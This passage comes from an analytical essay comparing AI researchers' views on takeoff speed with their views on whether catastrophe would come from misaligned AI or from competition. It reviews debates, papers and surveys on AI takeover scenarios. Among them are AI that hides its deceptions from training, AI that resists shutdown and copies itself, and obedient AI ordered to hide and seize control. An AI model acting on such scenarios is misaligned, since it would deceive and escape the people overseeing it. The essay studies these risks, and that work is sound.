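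Christiano asked where this advantage would come from. He thought alignment research was the obvious remedy if ruthless companies win because misaligned AI is easier to build. He could also imagine that they would save more and pay less tax, though he thought this would work too slowly, or that keeping the Earth habitable would become very expensive, which he found implausible.

Critch replied with a story about two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A faction that cares only about efficiency develops inside one of them. The faction grows too quietly for anyone to regulate it, and makes its culture so productive that the other feels threatened and allows a similar faction to develop. Eventually the factions control both cultures, and later they lose control themselves. The AI does what the factions want throughout, so this catastrophe is much more clearly structural than the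 one in the Production Web.

When Christiano asked why the efficient faction would win, Critch said that others could often gain influence most easily by investing in it or copying it. He also drew on the writer Wei Dai's idea that groups with shared values can coordinate better than groups with mixed values. Factions devoted to production might therefore cooperate across borders more easily than the cultures that contain them.

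Christiano tested this on an imaginary widget industry. An American widget company would do better by selling its methods to Chinese rivals for a good price than by sharing them freely, and the sale would also benefit the United States. He couldn't see why the two widget industries would cooperate better than the two countries. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but he gave no example showing how such deals would overwhelm everyone else. He said he would try to sort out the main confusions in a new post.

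Christiano's doubts seem justified, because Critch had named a possible advantage without showing that it was large. But Christiano hadn't ruled out a large one. His savings calculation covers the losses from consumption, and nobody in the discussion measured the losses from moving carefully while rivals don't.

### Research that companies will do anyway

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about which problem needed more researchers, and their arguments were partly about how companies behave. Critch thought companies had strong reasons to make AI do what the companies wanted. He said he would recommend alignment to an additional researcher if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to do this, but he didn't expect them to stop. He thought far fewer people who worried about extinction were working on how AI-enhanced companies and countries could bargain with each other than on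 alignment. He thought a second Paul Christiano would do more good by working on problems with many AI systems and many people, though he wasn't asking Christiano himself to change fields.

Christiano answered that companies in the Production Web are already trying to control their AI and failing. Few people were working on alignment in 2021, so a few more would make a large proportional difference, and he thought it would be hard to expand the field quickly later. Companies might also be content with misaligned AI that pleases the board and passes its audits. He added that AI progress might be quite fast, which would make it harder to solve the problem just in time. This was one of the few points where he used speed in the argument, and he used it to argue about when people should work on alignment, not to explain what goes wrong.

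They also disagreed about what alignment research achieves. Critch believed that companies release a technology once it is reliable enough, so research that makes AI more reliable mostly brings the release date forward. Christiano thought this was hard to reconcile with the Production Web, where companies choose less reliably aligned AI because it can do more. Critch explained that companies would wait only until AI was reliable enough to give them an advantage over their competitors, which might be well short of what humanity needs to survive. They left this question open because much of the information about companies' release plans is confidential.

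Shulman was sceptical of Critch's preferred research for another reason. Critch wanted more people to study multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems together in a shared environment. Shulman thought smart, aligned AI could do that work later. He agreed that coordination mattered, but thought the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, between the people developing AI, before anyone had aligned AI to help.

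By the end, Critch and Christiano were closer than their examples suggest. Critch wrote that the problem was "failing to cooperate on alignment", and that solving it required people to be good at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano said they seemed to broadly agree. He had also said that AI progress creates or worsens many existential risks besides misalignment, although he thought intent alignment was enough to prevent the Production Web. Critch still saw bargaining as the weaker part of humanity's defences, while Christiano continued to think alignment was the easiest place to make progress.

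Rohin Shah, who summarized the discussion for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought Critch's scenario would no longer be very plausible if people greatly reduced either coordination failures or alignment failures. He guessed that technical researchers would do somewhat more good by working on intent alignment, other things being equal, but thought it mattered more which of the two topics interested a given person. Critch agreed emphatically.

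## Researchers who fit the claim and researchers who do not

Critch and Christiano could disagree about the cause of catastrophe without disagreeing about takeoff speed, but they are only two people. Other researchers have published their views on both questions, and their statements can serve as case studies. A useful case study includes what someone expects of takeoff, what they think is most likely to cause catastrophe, and what they work on, though their work is the least reliable evidence of the three.

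### Gradual takeoff, technical danger

Christiano is the clearest exception to the common explanation, since he argued for a slow takeoff in 2018 and has put misaligned AI at the centre of his catastrophe scenarios since 2019. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* he describes a world where, before anything goes wrong, AI runs factories and investment firms, writes most code and does most of the monitoring of other AI. He thinks AI systems acting together could disempower humanity in that world, and he expects this to be true even in futures that turn out well. In his view, the outcome depends on whether the systems are motivated to do so, and they might be, because training may teach AI to hide its deceptions instead of giving them up.

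Google DeepMind's safety researchers look like another exception. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for AI that performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The researchers find it plausible that such AI will exist by 2030. Rohin Shah, the lead author, took part in the 2021 conversations with Yudkowsky and thought a large jump in AI progress unlikely.

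The plan relies on what they call approximate continuity, meaning they expect no large jumps in AI's general abilities without a matching increase in computing power, data and research effort. If developers went in a single step from chatbots to AI that could replace all human work, they would very likely overlook some major problem. With continuity, they can test their methods on each generation of AI and prepare only for the abilities that the next few increases in scale might bring.

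They accept small surprises that are rare, affect only a narrow ability, and don't take AI from hopeless to reliable in one step. The evidence they cite for continuity is fairly good. One group of researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Another group forecast broad test scores over a tenfold increase in computing power and was off by up to 20 points.

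But this kind of continuity is compatible with a fast takeoff. Shah and colleagues write that they don't assume any limit on how quickly AI improves over time. Suppose a certain amount of research always produces the same improvement, and humans need ten years to do that research. If AI could do it in a month, progress would be 120 times faster in calendar time but exactly on trend for the amount of research.

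They take this possibility seriously, and use an economic model to explain when it would lead to runaway growth. The growth rate of AI software efficiency, *A*, is proportional to *I*^λ / *A*^β, where *I* is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research effort rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if λ/β is above 1.

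Suppose β is 1. With a ratio of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would take about 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, an unlimited number of doublings would occur in less than eight years under the model, although some physical limit would stop the process first. With a ratio of 0.83, each doubling would take about an eighth longer than the last, so progress would slow down.

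The 0.83 figure is an actual estimate for computer chess, where the data are best. In several other areas of software, the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes its growth estimates too high, but it also assumes that nobody builds more computers, which makes them too low. Shah and colleagues conclude that people should be prepared for runaway growth. Their plan is therefore a case of continuous takeoff, and only possibly of slow takeoff.

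Their choice of risks is also weaker evidence than it looks. They divide the dangers of AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but address only the first two. They leave out mistakes, such as an AI overloading a power line it didn't know needed repair, partly because they think mistakes are significantly less likely to cause severe harm. They make no such claim about structural risks, which they leave out because each one tends to need its own solution, often involving new norms or institutions, and an AI developer is badly placed to provide it.

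The plan gives the gradual loss of human control described by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues as an example of what it leaves out, and it calls governance "equally if not more important" than technical work. It is therefore good evidence of what a company's technical staff think they can do, but poor evidence of what they think would cause a catastrophe.

Shah and colleagues also define structural risks in a way that favours the common explanation. The harm must be one that no person or AI intends, and its cause must develop slowly enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. A war that two automated defence systems started and finished in an afternoon would not fit this definition well. Anyone who sorts catastrophes this way will find that the structural ones are slow, partly because the definition excludes fast ones.

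### Gradual change, structural danger

Kulveit and colleagues come closest to what the common explanation predicts. In January 2025 they contrasted their account with the abrupt takeover scenarios usually discussed in AI safety, and argued that even incremental improvements in AI could permanently disempower humanity. They locate the danger in the economy, culture and the state, and call for research on how to preserve human influence over all three.

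"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes between two kinds of control that people have over society. People exercise explicit control by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit control because institutions can't function without them. A government that wants to crush a protest has to consider whether its soldiers will obey, even if it never holds elections. If machines replace the soldiers, that restraint disappears without anyone changing a law. Similarly, a company that needs workers has to offer them something, and a film that needs human writers will probably reflect some human concerns.

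People normally use one institution to correct another. If companies pollute a river, voters can elect a government that regulates them, and newspapers can embarrass a government that won't. Kulveit and colleagues think this would become harder because the systems affect each other. A culture full of AI-generated material, for example, could change what voters ask for. By the time people wanted to use the state to restrain the economy, they might have lost much of their influence over the state as well.

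This argument is meant to show that catastrophe doesn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities, so someone can accept it and still expect a fast takeoff. They could put an 80% chance on a fast takeoff and think that gradual disempowerment was the main danger in the other 20%. But gradual disempowerment takes time, because companies and governments would need years to reorganize themselves around AI. If a single system seized control next week, there would be no gradual loss of influence. Anyone certain of a fast takeoff would therefore have little reason to fear gradual disempowerment, though even people certain of a slow takeoff could think it unlikely.

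The main objection is that if AI systems really try to serve their users, they should notice that their users are losing power and warn them, as Shulman argued against Critch in 2021. A slow takeoff makes this objection stronger because the systems would have years to warn them.

Kulveit and colleagues' answer follows from their mechanism, in which people may lose power even if they understand what is happening. Suppose an honest AI tells a company director that replacing staff with AI will eventually leave people with no influence over the economy. The director may agree and replace them anyway, because one company can't stop the process and would probably go bankrupt trying. People could try to stop it together through politics, but politics is one of the systems in which they are losing influence.

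This is a good answer for individuals and companies, but less so for the few powerful governments Shulman had in mind. Much depends on when the warnings come. Voters warned early would still have the power to act but might see little reason to, and by the time the warnings became more convincing, people might have lost that power. Kulveit and colleagues have shown how warnings could fail, but not that they probably would.

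Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks accounts like this leave out the more basic fact that people fight back. His paper *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines *Gradual Disempowerment* alongside a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which less severe harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, build up and combine until society collapses. Kasirzadeh also pairs gradual change with failing institutions, and she compares the result to a frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter.

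Jedlička objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, job losses weaken politics, which allows more job losses, and nobody organizes serious opposition. He finds this implausible because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers expect their bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. People who expect AI to take their jobs or influence might likewise strike, vote or riot against it well before it could do so.

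Opposition of this kind could stop gradual disempowerment, but it could also cause a different disaster. Jedlička proposes the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI, whether or not it ever arrives. This complicates the common explanation, because gradual improvement in AI could produce abrupt social upheaval. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would be strong enough to overcome the profits and military advantages that AI offers. But he is right that anyone who predicts a slow structural catastrophe must explain why years of resistance would fail.

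### Obedient AI and the first attack

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, gives a slow takeoff a more direct role in his argument. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he supposes that developers build AI that follows its users' orders. He thinks this is easier than building AI with good values of its own, and that the people running AI projects will prefer it anyway because they like power.

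In a fast takeoff, the first project could use its AI to stop every other project. Herd thinks this would be much harder in what he calls a "slow-ish" takeoff. The AI would be too weak to build anything like tiny machines that destroy the world's AI chips, so its owners would have to sabotage their rivals' computers and then monitor everyone indefinitely. That could fail or start a nuclear war. If nobody dares to try, more and more groups acquire obedient AI that can improve itself.

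Sooner or later, one of those groups might tell its AI to hide, improve itself and take over. The AI could build factories underground or far from Earth and develop weapons there until it had one that would work. Herd compares the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each player does better by betraying the others. When people play such a game repeatedly, they can punish a traitor in the next round, but here there may be no next round because whoever attacks first probably wins.

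In this argument, the danger grows quickly with the number of groups. Suppose each group has a 1% chance of attacking in any given year, independently of the others. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attack would be 26% with three groups, 60% with nine and more than 99% with fifty. Herd points out that the world has so far survived with nine nuclear powers, and he thinks people could also survive for a while with a handful of AI systems controlled by a few governments.

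Herd fits the common explanation in that he expects a fairly slow takeoff, thinks alignment is solvable, and fears what people will do with aligned AI. But his catastrophe requires AI development to be slow enough at first for many groups to catch up, and then fast enough for one of them to gain a decisive lead before the others notice. If self-improvement stayed slow, the other groups would have more time to find the hidden factories. The scenario is also partly misuse, because someone has to give the order.

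The kind of weapons may matter more than the speed of takeoff. Herd cites a similar argument by Eli Tyre that the danger depends on whether attack is easier than defence or the more intelligent side wins, and on whether people can build the weapons cheaply or secretly. If defence were easier, many groups could have obedient AI and none would gain much by attacking first.

Herd also mentions Steven Byrnes, the alignment researcher who answered Addison in 2021. Byrnes reached similar conclusions but focused on attacks by misaligned AI. Herd thinks such attacks are less likely because he expects AI to follow instructions reasonably well. So Herd's stated reason for locating the danger in people instead of AI is his belief about how hard alignment is.

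After discussing the argument with readers, Herd changed part of it. He decided the danger of letting AI spread was so obvious that the first groups to control it would probably try to stop everyone else, even at considerable risk. He hoped they would declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits, and use as little force as possible.

### Critch in 2024

Critch had become considerably more pessimistic by 2024, when he wrote a post explaining why he had gone to work on AI for healthcare. Kulveit and colleagues quote him as giving about a 50% chance of human extinction through *industrial dehumanization*, mostly between 2030 and 2040. In 2021 he had given a comparable outcome at least a 10% chance. In industrial dehumanization, as in his Production Web, industries gradually stop needing people and then stop providing what people need to live.

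His choice of work fits this fear. A healthcare company needs living patients to stay in business, so a large and technologically advanced healthcare industry would give part of the economy an incentive to keep people alive. This work is neither alignment research nor AI governance in the usual sense, and it would be hard to guess from his job alone which kind of pessimist he was.

Critch's dates put human extinction within sixteen years and imply a process that takes years, which is slow by the standards of the takeoff debate. He is a structural pessimist who expects gradual change, which is the combination of beliefs that the common explanation predicts. But he also thinks that the same kind of process can happen at any speed, and by his own account he doesn't hold one belief because of the other.

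### Yudkowsky's distrust of institutions

Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff and thinks alignment is extremely difficult, which is the combination the common explanation predicts for a technical pessimist. But he also has a very low opinion of institutions. His 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* is about why a society can keep doing something badly even when many people know how to do it better, often because nobody with the power to fix the problem has a reason to. A structural pessimist could agree with nearly all of this.

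This distrust also supports his takeoff forecast, because he expects regulation and general sluggishness to keep AI from changing the economy much beforehand. So his view of institutions helps produce the forecast that supposedly makes him a technical pessimist. If he came to think much better of governments and companies, he might expect more visible change before a catastrophe and more competent preparation for it, but he would still have his reasons for thinking alignment is hard.

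His remedy is also political. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems. He wanted governments to coordinate because he didn't believe researchers would solve alignment in time.

Even on takeoff, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's researchers are closer than the usual labels suggest. Shah and colleagues discuss five reasons he gave in 2008 for expecting sudden progress, including recursion, where AI improves the process that improves AI. They agree that such feedback could drastically speed up progress over time, but they don't expect it to cause jumps relative to the amount of computing power and research. They expect thousands of researchers working on many separate problems to smooth out individual breakthroughs. Their hope of testing safety methods as they go along depends on progress being smooth in this narrower sense.

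### Race, difficulty and time in one argument

Some people's reasons for pessimism are hard to separate. In December 2022, Christiano discussed alignment with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour made a single argument with three parts: AI companies are in a race to the bottom, alignment is hard in ways that people are bad at dealing with, and the race leaves too little time to get better at dealing with them. The race is a structural cause, and the difficulty is a technical one. The lack of time concerns how soon dangerous AI arrives, not how long takeoff lasts.

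Christiano asked whether Alfour expected companies to spend too little on alignment or to press ahead despite signs of danger. Christiano guessed that 5–50% of total investment would go to alignment, depending on how serious the risks looked. In his median scenario that ended badly, he thought concern about the risks would delay AI by one to two years. Alfour expected only 1–5% to go to alignment, but he was more worried that the money would achieve little because funders can't tell good alignment research from bad.

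Christiano pointed out that this has little to do with racing. If companies spent 30% of their budgets on alignment and only a tenth of that paid for useful work, they would get as much as from spending 3% perfectly. The shortfall would come from the difficulty of the research. Alfour's argument began with competition, but under questioning it came to depend in large part on the technical problem.

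The two men then found a disagreement that fits neither category well. Alfour feared that an AI system might be aligned when its developers finished training it, but later become part of something larger. It might store notes on the internet, use tools, find new ways of thinking and interact with other systems. The combination could pursue goals that nobody had given it, much as writing, markets and states have changed what people pursue. Christiano agreed that the usual alignment methods wouldn't help much here, but he expected future AI could handle the problem.

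Christiano's reason bears directly on takeoff speed. He argued that someone living before the invention of writing might have worried about how it would change human values, but could have left the problem to later generations, who would have had a long time to think about it. Alfour replied that AI would change much faster. Christiano answered that AI would also get faster at solving problems, so speed alone wouldn't make the situation worse. He said Alfour would have to show that AI systems would change in ways they were trying to avoid, without becoming equally good at preventing those changes. Alfour agreed that he had to show this, but they ran out of time before he could try.

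Christiano's list of possible topics included takeoff speeds, and Alfour's included the related idea of a sudden leap in ability that breaks existing alignment methods. Neither ended up treating the length of takeoff as the main disagreement. Alfour agreed that the main disagreement was whether narrowly aligned AI would become part of a larger system that isn't aligned. A conversation of a few hours can't settle what either man's deepest disagreement is, but it shows that people can search for one in good faith and find something other than takeoff speed.

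### Robin Hanson

The economist Robin Hanson has argued against a sudden takeoff since he debated Yudkowsky about it in 2008. He expects progress to come from many separate improvements spread across many organizations. He still expects economic disruption, however. Shah and colleagues cite his work from 2000, which found that very long-run growth patterns suggest growth could explode around the middle of this century.

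Hanson's case suggests that rejecting a fast takeoff is not enough to make someone a structural pessimist. He firmly rejects one, but the civilizational danger he has emphasized in recent years is *cultural drift*, which Kulveit and colleagues discuss as related to their own concerns. In the past, many small cultures competed, and those with harmful customs tended to shrink or disappear. Hanson thinks today's world has fewer distinct cultures and much weaker competition between them, so harmful customs can spread and last. His usual example is falling birth rates.

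Hanson worries that cultures face too little competition to stay healthy. This worry is structural in a broad sense because it concerns society as a whole, but it has little to do with how fast AI develops. It is also almost the reverse of Critch's fear that competition will destroy what people value. Hanson's view of takeoff removes one reason to fear a single all-powerful AI, but it hasn't led him to fear an AI race instead.

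### The cases together

The table shows where each of these people and teams belongs, with the main reservation about each placement.

| | Danger mainly in alignment | Danger mainly in competition or failed coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or continuous takeoff | Christiano; Shah and colleagues (continuous but possibly fast, and classified only by their work) | Kulveit and colleagues (a sudden jump is unnecessary, not ruled out); Herd (slow until the final attack); Critch (at any speed) |
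| Fast takeoff | Yudkowsky (who also distrusts institutions) | No clear case |

Hanson belongs in the slow row but in neither column, and Alfour gives reasons that fit both columns. Ngo and Kokotajlo, from the 2021 discussions, could join Christiano. Ngo expected fairly gradual progress and Kokotajlo thought a soft takeoff plausible, but both still expected catastrophe to come mainly from AI with the wrong goals.

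Christiano alone refutes the claim that technical pessimists are simply people who expect a fast takeoff. He has thought about takeoff speed as carefully as anyone, so it is hard to argue that he has overlooked what his forecast implies. His example is compatible with the weaker claim that expecting a slow takeoff makes people somewhat more likely to locate the danger in competition.

The empty cell gives that weaker claim some support. Critch has written stories in which a structural catastrophe happens fast, but none of these people says that kind of catastrophe is the most likely. The cell would be empty if competition between companies and governments takes time to cause a disaster. It might also be empty because people who write about structural risk want to draw attention to a neglected danger, which gives them good reason to describe the version least like abrupt takeover. Kulveit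 and colleagues, for example, present their argument as an alternative to abrupt takeover.

A handful of well-known cases can't show how strong the relationship is. Of the hundred invented people described earlier, 56 fit the common explanation (structural pessimists who expect a slow takeoff, and others who expect a fast one) and 44 don't. A writer could fill a chapter with ten accurate examples from either group.

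The cases aren't independent, either. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also wrote a 2020 paper with Critch on the risks of having many AI systems and many people with different goals. Christiano and Shah have long worked in the same small research community, and Christiano refers to Shah's explanation of deceptive AI in his own talk. People who share ideas about the cause of catastrophe are likely to share ideas about takeoff, so two researchers in the same cell may be little more than one piece of evidence.

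## What surveys of researchers can show

A survey can show how common each combination of beliefs is, because it can reach people who have never published a catastrophe scenario. It can test the usual explanation only if each respondent answers questions about both takeoff speed and the cause of catastrophe.

### Five scenarios and "other"

The closest attempt so far is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). The survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Three of the five were takeovers by misaligned AI: "Superintelligence", in which a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The other two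 were deliberate misuse of AI and a war between humans that AI had made worse.

No named scenario stood out. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each, and 20% for "other". But respondents disagreed widely. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 64% of respondents gave three or more scenarios 10% or less each. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

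The averages count against the simple version of the common explanation, that only people who expect a fast takeoff fear misaligned AI. Each named scenario had a mean of between 15% and 18%, so roughly two thirds of the probability that respondents gave to misaligned AI takeovers went to Christiano's two scenarios, which he wrote as alternatives to a sudden takeover by one AI. If the explanation were right, "Superintelligence" should have received most of that probability. But some respondents may have pictured Christiano's scenarios happening quickly, because the short descriptions they read didn't mention speed.

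Few of the options fit structural pessimists' views. War was the closest, but war is only one way competition can end badly. Critch didn't publish the Production Web until seven months later, and anyone who already feared something like it would probably have chosen "other". This may partly explain why "other" had the highest median, but the category also covered any technical failure not listed.

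Clarke and colleagues also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. These respondents may have come to expect a slower takeoff, or they may just have learned of alternative scenarios, most of which had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Someone who knew of no other scenario in 2014 might have given "Superintelligence" 80%, then cut that to 30% after reading about four more, without changing their mind about speed.

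The scenario also combines a fast takeoff, a single AI and hostile goals, so respondents who gave it a low probability may have doubted any one of the three. Someone who expected a fast takeoff with several competing AI systems, or with an AI that faithfully served a dictator, would have had to put that probability elsewhere.

Scott Alexander, who had access to the unpublished full paper, described a different pattern in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. People in government and policy were slightly more worried about war and misuse, and people in technical work were slightly more worried about technical failures. He found the graphs hard to read, but guessed the difference was something like 10% against 15%. This small difference doesn't show that someone's job shapes their view of the danger, because people may choose to work on the risks that already worry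 them. But a survey that found a link between beliefs about takeoff speed and beliefs about the cause of catastrophe would have to check that it wasn't just a difference between professions.

### What weak correlations mean

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked whether respondents who favoured one scenario tended to favour particular others. Clarke replied with the correlation coefficient for each pair of scenarios. The coefficient ranges from −1, when one answer always falls as the other rises, to 1, when the two rise and fall together perfectly. Clarke concluded that there were "only weak correlations between some scenarios".

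This is weaker evidence than it looks that researchers don't divide into a technical camp and a structural one, because requiring six answers to add up to 100% itself creates correlations between them. A respondent who raises "Superintelligence" from 10% to 60% has to take 50 points from the other five answers, an average of 10 points each.

We can calculate the size of this effect. If everyone's answers add up to 100%, the variance of the total is zero. The variance of a total equals the variances of its parts plus twice the covariance of each pair. Six answers make 15 pairs. If the six are interchangeable, each with variance *v*, and each pair has covariance *c*, then 6*v* + 30*c* = 0. So *c* = −*v*/5, and the correlation between any two answers is −0.2. We should therefore expect a coefficient of −0.2 when nothing links two scenarios, and a coefficient of zero suggests that people who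 favour one are slightly more likely than expected to favour the other.

The average coefficient can't show whether there are camps, either. The table compares three imaginary communities, with the six options sorted into two groups of three.

| Imaginary community | Correlation within a group | Correlation between groups | Average of all 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's answers vary at random | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
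| Six equal camps, each certain of a different option | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Two equal camps, each dividing its probability evenly within one group | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |

Clarke's weak correlations rule out the third community, so researchers in 2020 did not form two separate camps. The same correlations could come from either the first community or the second, even though everyone in the second has an extremely firm view of what will go wrong.

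The spread of answers helps a little here. In the second community, the average distance between a person's answer and the mean would be about 28 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues found average distances of 9 to 18 points, so real researchers disagreed a good deal but were far from completely polarized.

Respondents could also skip questions, so −0.2 is only an approximate baseline. They were supposed to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, and Clarke thought the correlations might have been stronger without this rule. The published means add up to slightly more than 100%, possibly because different people answered different questions.

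Even a strong correlation wouldn't have tested the common explanation, because nobody in this survey gave a separate forecast of takeoff speed. The sample may also have contained few people who expected a fast takeoff, since only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute.

### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021, Bensinger sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Their median estimates were a 20% chance that too little technical safety research would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been, and a 30% chance that AI systems would do so by not doing what the people deploying them wanted.

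The ten-point gap seems to represent misaligned AI that more research wouldn't have prevented, but its causes may be technical as well as structural. Some respondents gave structural reasons. One, who answered 26% and 66%, wrote that a developer might ignore a known solution, or that safe AI might be less capable and so lose out to its competitors. The same respondent also thought that alignment might be impossible, which is a technical reason.

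Others gave a higher figure for the first question than for the second. One answered 10% and 5%, reasoning that an enormous research effort might also prevent failures of coordination, including the Production Web. So the first question covered some structural catastrophes, while the second covered misaligned AI regardless of why people deployed it. Someone who thought alignment was unsolvable and someone who thought competition would force companies to release misaligned AI could have given the same answer to the second question.

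The differences between institutions were much larger than the gap between the questions. On the second question, the median was 70% among the five respondents from MIRI and 26% among those from the other named organizations. This is consistent with people who expect a fast takeoff worrying more about misaligned AI, but respondents didn't forecast takeoff speed, and MIRI's researchers share many other beliefs, such as that alignment is very hard. The figures measure how worried respondents were about misalignment, not whether they thought it was a bigger danger than competition.

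Comparing the two surveys shows how much the method matters. Clarke and his co-authors found a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe from any AI-related cause, including war and misuse. Bensinger found a median of 30% for misaligned AI alone, which should have been lower because it is only one of those causes. He surveyed a different mix of people and let them write in any number. Clarke's survey offered a list of options, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. If differences in method can help triple a median, they could easily create or hide a small difference between people who expect slow takeoffs and people who expect fast ones.

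### Tools and agents

Severin Field looked for clusters of beliefs among a wider group in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. Two thirds of them were academics, and only about 9% were safety researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied.

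Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself, and they thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

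None of the nine statements was about takeoff speed. One statement, that artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about, was about timing. Respondents also said how soon they wanted it built, which is a preference, not a forecast.

The clusters separate worried people from unworried people, not technical pessimists from structural ones. A structural pessimist might well agree that AI will be an obedient tool and still think the risk of catastrophe is high. Such people were probably uncommon in the sample, because the belief that AI is a tool went so consistently with the belief that people exaggerate the risk.

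When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic AI risk, one respondent said it was the idea that the risk came from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society". That answer links slow change with structural danger, as the common explanation predicts. Another respondent was more worried about unethical corporations than about evil AI, and didn't mention speed.

### Worried experts and sceptical forecasters

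The Forecasting Research Institute studied disagreement about AI risk in much more depth, but with only 22 people. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), eleven experts concerned about AI spent eight weeks discussing the risk with eleven sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events. The median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned experts and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

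Participants looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. For each one, they estimated how likely it was to happen and how high they would put the risk if it did. For example, a concerned participant might begin with a 25% chance of catastrophe. If a reassuring event had a 20% chance of happening and would cut this estimate to 6.2%, then the estimate would have to rise to 29.7% if the event didn't happen, because the two results, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25%.

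One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair of opponents. Near-term economic effects of AI, which are central to Christiano's idea of slow takeoff, did not seem to be a strong crux.

The concerned experts and the sceptics both gave around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. But the concerned experts' median date for AI displacing humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics therefore seem to expect something like a takeoff lasting centuries.

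They took slow progress mainly as a reason to expect any disaster later, and it didn't make them structural pessimists. They thought a catastrophe before 2100 was very unlikely, and the questions whose answers would have changed their minds most tended to be about lethal technologies and AI that sought power. However, Rosenberg and colleagues chose the two groups for their different levels of concern, so the comparison can't show why some concerned people fear misalignment and others fear competition. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, their summary of the project, notes that people within each group disagreed about which dangers were most likely, and suggests studying how those different stories affect people's forecasts.

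### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Field later interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere about what might happen once AI can do AI research, including both fast AI progress and its dangers. He published the results in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). His co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger, had both worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

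Seventeen of the 25 raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, with laws and institutions trailing behind. Six worried that whoever automated AI research first would gain too much power, and three worried that commercial pressure would override safety. These fears are at least partly structural, but they come from the prospect of fast progress, which is the reverse of what the common explanation predicts. For example, if AI improves tenfold while a parliament is debating one law, governance fails because of the speed.

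Field and colleagues counted how often each fear came up but did not compare the fears of people who expected faster and slower progress. One participant expected change to be gradual and easy to see. Learning whether gradualists worry about different things would require several more participants like him and a record of what each feared most.

In February 2026, 59 attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in the field, answered questions about AI timelines and spending priorities. On a scale from −2 (spend much less) to 2 (spend much more), they rated the danger of people using AI to seize power 0.78 on average, and takeover by misaligned AI −0.14. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk from misaligned AI, and those who expected it later towards spending less.

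This is the closest thing to a recent test, but it differs from a direct test in two ways. First, an early arrival of advanced AI isn't the same as a fast takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this point about *AI 2027*, which forecasts very early dates but may still be consistent with a gradual takeoff. Second, a person who thinks misaligned AI is the greatest danger might still want to spend the next dollar on something more neglected.

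None of these studies compares what the same people believe about takeoff speed with what they believe would cause a catastrophe, and no other published survey appears to do so.

### A survey that could settle the question

Two questions would be enough for a basic test:

1. Suppose AI can do nearly all research as well as human experts. How long will it then take for one or more AI systems to become powerful enough to take control of the world?
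2. Suppose AI has caused an existential catastrophe. How likely is it that the catastrophe would still have happened if every AI system had been trying to do what its own user or operator wanted?

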